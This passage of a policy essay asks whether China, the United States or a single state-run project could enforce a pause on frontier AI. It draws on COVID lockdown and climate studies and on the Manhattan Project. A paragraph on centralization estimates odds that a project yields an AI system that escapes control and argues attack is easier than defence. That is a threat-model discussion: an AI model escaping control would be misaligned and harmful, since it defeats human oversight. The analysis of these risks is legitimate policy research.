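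Local governments would also have to help enforce a slowdown, and many of them are investing heavily in AI. Anhui province has long supported iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that now builds large AI models, and Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west, has built much of its development plan around data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia were offering power subsidies that could halve the electricity bills of some large data centres using Chinese chips. Officials who have spent public money on a computing centre need customers for it, and a halt would leave them with empty buildings and a poor record when they seek promotion.

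China's campaign for cleaner air offers a precedent. In its first years, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong shielded local factories until central inspectors arrived. Beijing could bypass local officials more easily when monitoring frontier AI laboratories, because there are only a handful and it could put its own staff in each. But it would depend on local help for the checks the treaty would require on cloud companies, their customers and the supply of chips. The return of crypto mining suggests that such help can be patchy.

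The treaty also relies partly on companies to supervise themselves through internal safety reviews and accurate reports. Chinese technology companies compete fiercely on thin margins, and few have a safety team with enough standing to tell the founder to stop. Uneven enforcement further weakens self-supervision, because a manager who has seen regulators ignore most violations and then punish one company severely may conclude that political connections matter more than compliance.

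Party committees inside companies might supply some of the missing pressure. Many large private firms in China have one, and its members already see more of the business than an outside inspector would. If the Party made enforcing the moratorium their duty, they could report a forbidden project early and tell engineers that the order was serious. In the yuan example, they would only have to raise the chance of detection from 10 to 25 per cent to make defiance unprofitable. American companies have no equivalent body with a duty to the government. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and several of the directors who had removed him left the board.

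The usefulness of Party committees would depend on who belonged to them. In private companies, the Party secretary is often a senior employee, and sometimes an executive, whose career and savings depend on the firm. That gives the secretary much the same reasons to keep quiet as a city official who protects a factory. The committees would be more reliable if the Party appointed outsiders with technical training, paid them itself and moved them to another company every few years.

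### Competition between national champions

AI companies have more at stake than the company in the yuan example. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, up from $31.5 billion in an earlier round the same summer, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. As a crude estimate, if defying a halt would gain a company another $18.5 billion and the worst penalty were losing a $50 billion business, the company would comply only when the chance of detection was above 37 per cent, almost double the 20 per cent in the first example. Prison sentences would lower that threshold, and hopes of political protection would raise it.

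The state also invests in these companies. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in a funding round for DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI start-up. As shareholders, they may learn more about the company's plans than a regulator would, but they also lose money if it stops development. State investment does not necessarily bring state control. According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, founder Liang Wenfeng led the company's fundraising himself and so kept control of it. He had repeatedly told investors that he was committed to building AGI.

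DeepSeek and Moonshot are becoming national champions, companies a government favours because it treats their success as the country's own. China has several in AI, and they compete with one another as well as with American companies. The Los Angeles Times article *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026) counted five major Chinese model launches in eight weeks that summer. The "death zone" is the part of a chart of price against ability where a model is both more expensive and weaker than DeepSeek's. A company there has little to offer customers, and one that paused alone could end up there within months.

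Calls to slow down had no visible effect on these releases. In September 2026, the month Amodei published his essay, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten leading Chinese companies. NDTV Profit reported that an engineer who had worked on DeepSeek's latest models rejected the idea of pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

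The figure of 16 exaggerates the pace at the frontier. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, Nikkei included models that generate images and speech, and several of the others were small, cheap versions. The website BenchLM, which counts only language models, lists 2 Chinese releases in the first quarter of the year, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. American companies released 59 over the same nine months, about 50% more than the Chinese total. They also launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models in September, according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. A better sign of Chinese ambition is Alibaba's announcement on 22 September that it planned a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Its August flagship had about 2.4 trillion.

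A strong government could use this rivalry to its advantage. A company that fears falling behind might willingly accept a halt if all its competitors had to stop too, and the Chinese leadership can order them all to stop on the same day. Because there are several leading companies, it can also punish one as a warning to the others without losing the whole industry, which makes the threat more believable.

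Keeping every company stopped is difficult because when the others obey, a company that secretly continues has more to gain, since it will be the only one with a better model. Each company therefore has to trust that inspectors are watching the others. Officials in a city that hosts one leading company have reason to suspect that another city is being lenient with its own, and may respond by being lenient too. Merging the companies into one project would remove this rivalry but give the state a much larger stake in the project's success.

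### Influence in Beijing and Washington

Angela Huyue Zhang, whose pyramid model helps explain the 2021 crackdowns, argues that China has chosen to regulate its AI companies leniently. In her view, the published rules look strict but do little to protect the public beyond controlling information, and they signal to investors and local governments that the state wants the industry to grow. She thinks this leniency may help Chinese companies compete in the short term, but regulation could fall behind the technology and leave the country exposed to serious accidents.

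The concession that companies won over training data in 2023 and the state's investments both support her argument. But leniency can end abruptly. The Straits Times notes a report that regulators have opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot, and says it is unclear how the tighter oversight will affect Moonshot's plan to sell shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. That plan gives the government another way to pressure the company, as Ant Group's suspended share sale showed. However, an investigation into data security is very different from one into whether a model could escape control, and it does not show that Beijing has changed its mind about growth.

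Chinese companies influence policy mainly by being useful. They provide growth, tax revenue and a technology that the leaders want, and their engineers have expertise that officials need. They can lobby officials in private, and their staff help draft the technical standards that regulators later apply. They can't safely finance an opposition politician or campaign against the Party's policy. If the leadership decides that an AI company is a threat, the company can lose its influence with top officials very quickly, as Jack Ma did.

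American companies have influence that is harder to take away, partly because they invest so much. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that without the AI boom, other activity would have made up part of the difference. Even so, a president who halted frontier AI would risk a fall in the stock market and a weaker economy before the next election.

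AI companies also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry also sometimes loses, as in July 2025, when many technology investors wanted a ban on state AI laws and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

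The rivalry with China may help these companies more than any donation. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, a Bloomberg columnist suggested that Chinese advances could be a "gift" to American AI firms because they strengthened the case against regulation, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts*. Later that summer, when asked about new safety controls on American models, President Trump said he did not want to restrict the companies to the point where "we come in second to China", the Los Angeles Times reported.

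By September, however, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, and Trump still refused. American politicians evidently did not need the companies to persuade them that the race mattered. A company that has spent years warning Washington about China may find it hard to drop that argument when it wants regulation.

Business influence interferes with a slowdown at different stages in the United States and China. In the United States, it is strongest before the government issues an order, when companies can lobby Congress and donors can threaten a politician's career, and it continues in court afterwards. But the largest developers are few enough for a federal agency to deal with directly, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. In China, companies have less power to stop leaders who are determined to act. Their best chance to resist comes later, when the order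 reaches a city that has built its growth plan around them and officials there have to decide how closely to check compliance.

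## Cross-country evidence on costly policies

China and the United States differ in wealth, size, history and much else besides their political systems, so comparing the two cannot show how much the political system matters. Social scientists try to get around this problem by comparing a hundred or more countries, but too few governments have restricted frontier AI for such a comparison. The nearest substitutes are COVID-19 lockdowns and limits on greenhouse gas emissions, which also impose heavy burdens early to prevent greater harm later.

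### Measuring regimes and results

Researchers measure regime type with numerical scores. Polity, an American dataset, scores countries from −10 to 10 according to how rulers gain office, what limits their power and how openly people can compete for influence. Researchers usually count a country with a score of 6 or more as a democracy. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys several thousand experts on the countries they know. Its electoral democracy index combines their ratings of elections, voting rights, freedom of association and freedom of expression into a score from 0 to 1, which some researchers multiply by 100.

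Neither score measures centralized state control directly. In 2018 Polity gave China and Laos the same score, −7, though the Chinese state is far better equipped to inspect a data centre. Britain counts as a full democracy even though it has only one veto player by Tsebelis's count.

Some indexes also mix regime type with state capacity. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, criticise the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index for including corruption and how well civil servants carry out policy. If countries that score well on it also handle a pandemic well, the reason could be their elections or their competent officials. They therefore measure state capacity separately, mainly by V-Dem's rating of how impartially officials follow the rules.

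Measuring success also requires separating the rule a government announces, whether people obey it, and whether the harm falls. A strict lockdown that everyone ignores would do well only on the first measure. Conversely, the small fall in travel in South Korea did not mean its policy had failed, because widespread testing contained its first outbreak early. For AI, the equivalent measures would be the order to stop, how much training actually stops, and how much safer people are as a result.

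### Strict lockdowns and the fall in travel

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023), in *Disease and democracy*, measured how strict the announced Covid rules were and how far people complied with them in more than 130 countries, up from 111 in their first estimates in 2020. They measured strictness with an Oxford index of school closures, travel restrictions, stay-at-home orders and similar rules, and compared how far each government tightened them as confirmed infections rose. Autocracies responded about 17 per cent more strictly than democracies to the same rise in infections.

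To measure compliance, the three economists used Google's records of visits to shops, parks, stations and workplaces, which come from people who let the company track their phones. A 10 per cent increase in strictness went with a fall in travel of about 5 per cent in democracies and about 4 per cent in autocracies.

The two differences nearly cancel out. If an autocracy's rules are 1.17 times as strict and each degree of strictness has 0.8 times the effect, the combined effect is about 0.94 times that in a democracy (1.17 × 0.8). This rough calculation suggests that after the same rise in infections, travel fell by about as much under either kind of government.

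The economists looked at changes within each country, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as a government always hiding half of all infections. But if officials hid a growing share as the outbreak got worse, their government would appear to react more strictly to each reported infection than it really did. The economists acknowledged on the economics website VoxEU that their correlations do not establish causes.

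These findings suggest that people may accept restrictions more readily from a government they helped to choose. Another possible explanation is that people who read honest news about a frightening disease stay at home without being told to, which the phone records would show as compliance. An AI company has no comparable reason to stop training voluntarily while its rivals carry on.

Travel also fell further in countries with greater state capacity, measured by the armed forces' share of the workforce, and the gap between democracies and autocracies remained after controlling for this. But army size is a poor guide to what officials can find out and inspect. Eritrea, for example, has one of the world's largest armies relative to its population, yet few people would expect it to audit a computing centre well.

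A more serious limitation for AI is that Google published no such travel records for China, which blocks most Google services. The finding on compliance therefore leaves out the most important autocracy in frontier AI. China's lockdowns also did the most to create the belief that autocracies enforce policies better.

### Which governments acted first

Democracies may have been slower to restrict people in the first place. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, ordered people to stay at home and shut workplaces. They found that democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and that the most firmly established democracies were particularly slow. They concluded that entrenched rights are difficult to override. But many democracies took the same measures once the threat of death became severe enough. Democracies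 also differed widely from one another, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Part of the explanation may be that governments copied their neighbours. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, between 15 January and 30 March 2020. Almost 80 per cent of these countries adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March, although their hospitals, populations and outbreaks were very different.

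The study used an event history model, which estimates how likely a government that has not yet adopted a measure is to adopt it on a given day. Each earlier adoption by a country in the same region raised that likelihood by about 32 per cent. Each extra point on V-Dem's 100-point index lowered it by about 6 per cent, though the uncertainty range ran from almost zero to 12 per cent. The country's own death rate did very little to predict adoption.

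Two countries in the sample typically differed by nine points on the democracy index. A score nine points higher multiplies the adoption rate by about 0.57, while having two more neighbours adopt the measure multiplies it by about 1.74. The product is close to 1, so two more neighbours adopting were enough to offset a typical difference in democracy.

Besides copying, the pattern could also arise because neighbours exchange travellers and so tend to face a virus at about the same time. The average score in the sample was 83, so Sebhatu and colleagues were mostly comparing strong democracies with somewhat weaker ones, and their results provide little evidence about dictatorships.

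Studies of more countries conflict on how quickly democracies responded to COVID-19. *COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviewed articles from the first two years of the pandemic and found mixed results on timing. Chiplunkar and Das compared 125 countries and found that non-democracies imposed stricter rules before their first confirmed case, but that democracies closed the gap within a week of their own first case. Lins and co-authors studied 168 countries and found that regime type had no major influence on how soon after the first case governments ordered strict isolation. Dempere studied 156 countries and found that the most democratic had the mildest rules but responded the quickest. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* covered 173 countries over a longer period, up to October 2021, and found that democracies responded more slowly and with milder rules.

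Some of this disagreement probably comes from the date researchers use as the starting point when they measure how quickly a government responded. Many use the date of a country's first confirmed case, which depends on how much the country tests and how honestly it reports. A government that detects the virus three weeks late will seem to react very quickly.

Governments can also act quickly because they are poorly prepared. According to *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, less democratic countries acted earlier on average, but so did poorer ones. The widest gap was in preparedness for a health emergency. Less prepared countries waited an average of 10 days after detecting their first case, and better prepared ones waited 22. A government with few intensive-care beds has good reason to close schools at once, whether or not it was elected. Cronert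 (2022), in *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, argues that the timing of closures reflects how governments weigh precaution against proportionality, meaning whether a measure's benefits justify the disruption. On that view, a government that locks down late may have judged the trade-off differently rather than been unable to enforce a lockdown sooner.

### Deaths, reported and unreported

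Knutsen and Kolvani found that, by late September 2021, 91 relatively democratic countries had officially reported an average of about 116 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 39 in 81 relatively autocratic countries.

They then turned to excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. These are harder to hide, according to research published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, because even badly run countries record a death in several independent registers. To falsify the total, a government would have to coordinate many offices, which is much harder than leaving COVID-19 off a death certificate.

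| Average deaths per 100,000 people, to September 2021 | More democratic countries | More autocratic countries |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 116 | 39 |
| Estimated but not reported | 51 | 152 |
| Total | 167 | 191 |

The official figures suggest that autocracies had a third as many deaths as democracies, but the estimated totals suggest they had slightly more. Once Knutsen and Kolvani allowed for income, age and other differences, democracy on its own had no clear relationship with excess deaths.

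Greater state capacity was associated with fewer excess deaths. Moving from the lowest to the highest rating for impartial administration was associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. This association also depended on regime type. In countries with at least moderately impartial officials (roughly the level of Mexico or Poland, or higher), more democracy was associated with fewer deaths. Where officials were least impartial, more democracy may have been associated with somewhat more deaths.

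In the most autocratic countries, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the effect of better administration from zero, which fits poorly with the argument that a strong, unchecked state enforces best. There may still be an effect, since the estimate is imprecise because few very autocratic states have highly impartial officials. China could easily be an exception to the pattern.

Deliberate concealment explains only part of the missing deaths. Belarus stopped publishing general mortality figures in 2020, but hacked passport records suggested that excess deaths were about 14 times the official COVID-19 toll. In Tanzania, whose president declared the country free of the virus, estimated excess deaths were more than a thousand times the official toll. Peru, a democracy, had undercounted because it lacked tests. When it began to count deaths among people with symptoms or known contacts,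 its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764.

The excess-death estimates come from *The Economist*, which had no usable mortality records for many countries and filled the gaps with a machine-learning model. Some of the model's 121 inputs describe political regimes, including two V-Dem indexes. If the model has learned that autocracies tend to have more unreported deaths, it may assign more of them to an autocracy without records, and any comparison of regimes will then partly reflect that assumption. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge the problem and point out that these inputs are a small share of the total. Their data also end the year before China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, so China's figures still reflect that policy.

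Other studies suggest that capable, honest officials matter but don't agree on how much regime type adds. An early analysis, *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality*, found that state capacity explained death rates better than a government's accountability to its citizens did. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) found better health outcomes in more effective states after adjusting for other factors. An article in *The Lancet* credited mainly people's trust in one another and in government, and found only a small role for state capacity. A commentary on that article from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, confirmed that trust was important but found a larger role for capacity.

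McMann and Tisch found in their analysis that democracies prevented more deaths per person than other regimes. They attributed the difference to political corruption. All types of regime adopted restrictions, but corrupt officials undermined them, most of all in hybrid regimes (which mix elections with authoritarian practices) and to a lesser extent in fully authoritarian ones.

State capacity is hard to separate completely from regime type. If elections and a free press help keep officials honest, a study that adjusts for honesty leaves out part of democracy's effect. But if officials are honest for reasons that predate democracy, a study that doesn't make this adjustment overstates democracy's effect.

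### Authoritarian environmentalism

The belief that autocracies might handle slow, costly problems better has a longer history in environmental politics, where Jonas's remarks on tyranny were an early example. In *The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism* (2010), the political scientist Mark Beeson argued that environmental damage would make authoritarian rule more common in East and South-East Asia, because governments would find it harder to keep order by consent as land, water and clean air became scarcer. He thought some authoritarian regimes might also cope better than the region's democracies, though he did not welcome this.

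Bruce Gilley defined the idea more precisely in 2012, in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*. Under authoritarian environmentalism, a few central agencies make policy with advice from scientists and technical experts. Other people take part only when the state mobilises them to carry out policy. Supporters expect such a system to act quickly, plan for the long term and overrule industries that profit from pollution. Critics say it shuts out the journalists and campaigners who would notice if a factory ignored the rules.

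Gilley concluded from China's record that the approach was better at producing policies than results. For example, China's leaders had promised to cut the energy used per unit of economic output by 20 per cent between 2006 and 2010. As the deadline approached, some local governments cut off electricity to factories, and in places to homes as well. Many factories kept running on diesel generators, which are dirtier and less efficient. Local officials had certainly taken the order seriously, and the official cut was 19.1 per cent, very close to the target. But some of their measures in the final months did more to improve the statistics than to improve air quality.

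Democracies have a similar gap between promises and results. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009). They measured political commitment, such as ratifying climate treaties and reporting to the treaty bodies, separately from the level and trend of emissions. More democratic countries made stronger commitments, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous.

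Their explanation is that a country bears the whole cost of cutting its emissions, while the benefit goes to everyone, and much of it to people not yet born. Voters who want their government to sign a treaty may still punish it for raising the price of petrol. An AI slowdown is partly similar, because the country that slowed down would give up income, while its rivals would also become safer.

In *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018), Marina Povitkina compared 144 countries between 1970 and 2011. More democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions where corruption was low, but did no better than authoritarian regimes where it was high. Companies that can bribe inspectors can avoid complying with a law without having to block it in parliament.

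Her result resembles the pandemic findings of Knutsen and Kolvani and of McMann and Tisch, even though lockdowns work within weeks and climate policy takes decades. In all three analyses, the conduct of officials explains much of the difference that a simple comparison of regimes would attribute to democracy or autocracy. This is encouraging, but the studies are not fully independent, because they compare many of the same countries and the countries with honest officials also tend to be rich.

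### What false figures do to the comparisons

Misreporting affects economic data too, and most of these studies use national income to make countries comparable. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez checked official growth against satellite images of lights at night, which usually get brighter as an economy grows. Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in brightness.

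The difference remained when he controlled for the structure of the economy and many other features, which suggests that it didn't arise because autocracies had industries that produce more without using more light. It was also larger in the parts of national income that depend most on government information and are hardest for outsiders to check. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent.

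A hypothetical case shows how this could distort an environmental comparison. Suppose an autocracy exaggerates its growth rate by 35 per cent, reporting 8 per cent a year for five years when the true rate is 5.9 per cent. Over the same period its energy use, which it reports accurately, rises by 20 per cent. By the official figures, energy used per unit of output has fallen by about 18 per cent, nearly double the true fall of 10 per cent.

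Those figures can be wrong as well. In 2015, revised official data showed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. The revision followed an economic census, so the error may be due more to poor record-keeping than to deceit. Researchers who estimate emissions from fuel statistics had been using figures that were too low.

Most of these errors make autocracies look better, so a study that uses official data will tend to overrate their enforcement. Researchers can't correct for this by simply marking every autocracy down, because Martínez's figure describes a general pattern, not how far any one government's numbers are wrong. Data on AI would be even less reliable, because satellites can detect a city's lights and perhaps a large data centre's cooling equipment, but not what the centre's chips are computing.

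### From the average autocracy to frontier AI

Hardly any of these studies follow a policy all the way from the order to the result.

| Study | Countries | Announcing the policy | Securing compliance | Achieving the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, lockdowns | 111 in the first estimates | Autocracies stricter | Travel fell less in autocracies under equally strict rules | Not measured |
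| Sebhatu and colleagues, lockdowns | 36 | Stronger democracies slightly slower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Knutsen and Kolvani, pandemic deaths | Up to 175 | Not measured | Not measured | No clear effect of democracy alone, fewer deaths with impartial officials |
| Bättig and Bernauer, climate | 185 | Democracies committed to more | Not measured | Ambiguous |
| Povitkina, climate | 144 | Not measured | Not measured | Democracies did better where corruption was low |

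The evidence that autocracies act more forcefully comes from the pandemic and is about announcing policies. Bättig and Bernauer found the reverse for climate policy. No study in the table found that autocracies were better at securing compliance or achieving results, but only one study covers compliance, which is the main issue for an AI slowdown.

Even a perfect study of compliance would reveal little about China, because these methods estimate averages. Knutsen and Kolvani count each country once, so China has the same weight as Djibouti among the 81 more autocratic states. If China scored 80 on some scale of enforcement and the other states all scored 40, the average would be about 40.5. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that autocracies enforce badly and be wrong about China, the one that builds frontier AI. The average for democracies would reveal just as little about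 the United States, which has more veto players than most democracies and a far larger AI industry. Comparing only the countries at the frontier would not help, since they differ in too many other ways.

Lockdowns and a halt on frontier training also differ in who has to obey. A lockdown has to change the behaviour of millions of people, too many for the police to watch constantly, so public trust matters a great deal. A training halt would apply to a few companies that are easy to locate. The public's willingness to comply, which may have helped democracies in 2020, would matter much less, and a government's power over a handful of executives would matter more. This difference favours the case for central control, but the cross-country studies cannot measure by how much.

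Copying between governments would probably work differently for AI too. A government that kept its schools open in March 2020 after its neighbours closed theirs gained no advantage over them and risked being blamed for deaths. In AI, each government fears falling behind, so the kind of pressure that spread lockdowns across Europe in two weeks could instead discourage slowdowns.

The findings on state capacity may carry over better, since any government that wants to stop a training run needs officials who can find it and won't take a bribe to ignore it. But a general rating of the civil service can mislead, because a country may collect taxes honestly and still employ nobody who can tell from a data centre's records whether its customers are training a forbidden model.

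## Whether a single state-run AI project would be easier to pause

A market democracy could centralize AI development without giving up elections or independent courts. Its legislature could merge the leading companies into one public project, or close all but the leader. If one project is easier to stop than several competing companies, it could gain some of the enforcement power that people credit to authoritarian states.

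### What the proposals are for

Supporters of a single or publicly owned AI project want very different things from it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would end up running an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead over China to allow some caution in the final stages of development.

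Others are more concerned with money and power at home. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors lose faith in them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to acquire shares in AI companies through a stock tax, according to Fortune (2026). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes any government ownership or central management.

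U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have treated nationalization as a possible safety measure. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The department would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Congress has not enacted the bill.

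The most ambitious plans are international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI, with member states forbidding everyone else to build it. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a plain-English draft treaty. Its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but describes the note as unfinished.

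These purposes affect how willing the owner would be to pause. The owner of a project created to beat China would consider it a failure if it stopped and China didn't. A project created to share profits with the public earns less while it is paused. The MAGIC proposal puts safety first but leaves open how governments would agree to the ban it depends on.

### Why one project might be easier to stop

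Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers the most direct comparison of one project with several, using "Western" to mean mostly American. It accepts that a merger would reduce racing at home, since a lone project has no domestic competitor to take its customers while it pauses. But it argues that the reduction would probably be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them.

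Public money might also make a pause easier to afford. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year, which the company would owe even if it trained nothing. A government could bear such a loss more easily than shareholders could. But if it bought the company, it would inherit the contracts, and it would soon face criticism for paying for idle data centres.

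A president could stop a single state-run project by memorandum, as Nixon stopped the biological weapons programme, because it would have one chain of command. Monitoring would also be simpler, because inspectors would have only one organisation's records to check. However, they might have just as many buildings to visit, since the merged project would probably keep its predecessors' data centres, and they would still have to look for anyone training a forbidden model outside the project.

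Fewer developers could also mean a lower risk of disaster. A commenter on another copy of the note, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some dangerous ones. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23 per cent. The commenter thought an earlier, safe system would offer little protection, because attacking humanity is easier than defending it.

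One of the note's authors replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. A careful laboratory could find a method for others to copy, or produce evidence that persuades everyone to slow down. The disagreement is largely about whether the first success can protect people from a later failure. The urn calculation also assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent, which is doubtful because laboratories that use similar methods may make the same mistake. Later in the discussion, the author had become more worried about racing and guessed that two projects were better than either one or six.

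Another commenter thought that centralization would greatly slow progress even if nobody ordered a pause, citing fusion energy, where one faction won most of the government money for large machines of a single design. Others blamed fusion's slow progress on inadequate magnets and materials. Even if bureaucracy slows AI work, it may slow safety research just as much.

Setting up the project could take longer than the emergency allows. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A forced merger of AI companies would probably also need a statute, so the merger would have to come well before the danger it was meant to address.

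An international consortium would also need rules about who can stop it. If every member had to approve each large training run, a single worried government could block the next one. If stopping work already under way required a majority vote, the members who expected to gain most from it could keep it going. The consortium would end competition with a foreign rival only if China joined, which one of the note's authors thought very unlikely.

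### What a merger would take away

Competing laboratories have the expertise to recognise one another's failures and a commercial reason to expose them. Forethought warns that a single project would leave fewer people able to reveal malpractice. In 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to check its own records. A single project would have no second company to respond in this way.

Government secrecy would make faults in the project harder to expose. An engineer at a private laboratory can resign, criticise the laboratory in public and work for a competitor. An engineer on a classified project could be prosecuted for describing a fault, and if the project had a monopoly, there would be no other employer in the field. Officials could appoint internal critics with full access, but those critics would depend on the project's leaders for their clearances.

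The state that owns the project may also want it to move quickly. A defence ministry or intelligence agency that adopts AI for cyberattacks or military planning will want better models for the same reasons it wanted the first ones. Forethought points out that pooling American computing power could widen the US lead, leaving more time to pause. But if leaders had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it politically harder to give up some of that lead by pausing. China might also speed up in response, and then the lead might not grow at all.

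The note concludes, with little confidence, that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rules limiting the project would be policy, which a government could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. The note also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project, if it really would stop when told to.

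### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

The atomic bomb programme had many of the features that should make a project easy to stop. General Leslie Groves ran it for the US Army with government money, and the president could have closed it without approval from a court or shareholders. Its original justification also disappeared before it had built a weapon.

That justification was the fear that Germany would get the bomb first. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the fear faded. It peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, as the United States moved from research to production. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere, but Groves would not treat this as final while a German bomb remained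 a definite possibility. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

That November an Allied intelligence mission reached Strasbourg, where German physicists had worked. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read their papers and found that Germany had not begun to separate the form of uranium it needed for a bomb, according to HistoryNet. Groves apparently doubted this until the Allies had seized Germany's scientists and materials the following spring. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb 69 days later. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

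Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, Rotblat asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

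Rotblat's departure could not start an argument among his colleagues. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviets. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

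Rotblat gathered others' reasons for staying from conversations he had before and long after he left. Most often, they were curious whether the theory would work and wanted to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Some expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let someone else decide.

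In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat also described a gradual shift in the reason for building the bomb, from deterrence to finishing the war quickly. In a memo quoted by Makhijani, Groves later wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". If so, many scientists had misunderstood the project's purpose, and the news from Strasbourg removed their reason for building the bomb but not Groves's.

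The Manhattan Project outlived its stated purpose because the people with the power to end it wanted the bomb. No president tried to stop it, so it is not evidence that a single state project cannot be stopped, and we do not know whether its staff would have obeyed an order to halt. Nixon had similar control over the biological weapons programme and ended it. The two cases suggest that state ownership makes it easier for leaders to order a halt but does little to make them want one.

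An AI project may also behave differently. The United States was still fighting Japan in 1945, and the bomb was nearly ready. A German bomb was an outside threat, whereas a dangerous AI system might endanger its builders, so a warning about it could lead more of them to resign. Rotblat wrote his account some forty years later, after a long campaign against nuclear weapons. There is also no comparison case to show whether several competing bomb projects would have stopped sooner, though there is no obvious reason they would have.

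### Ownership and control

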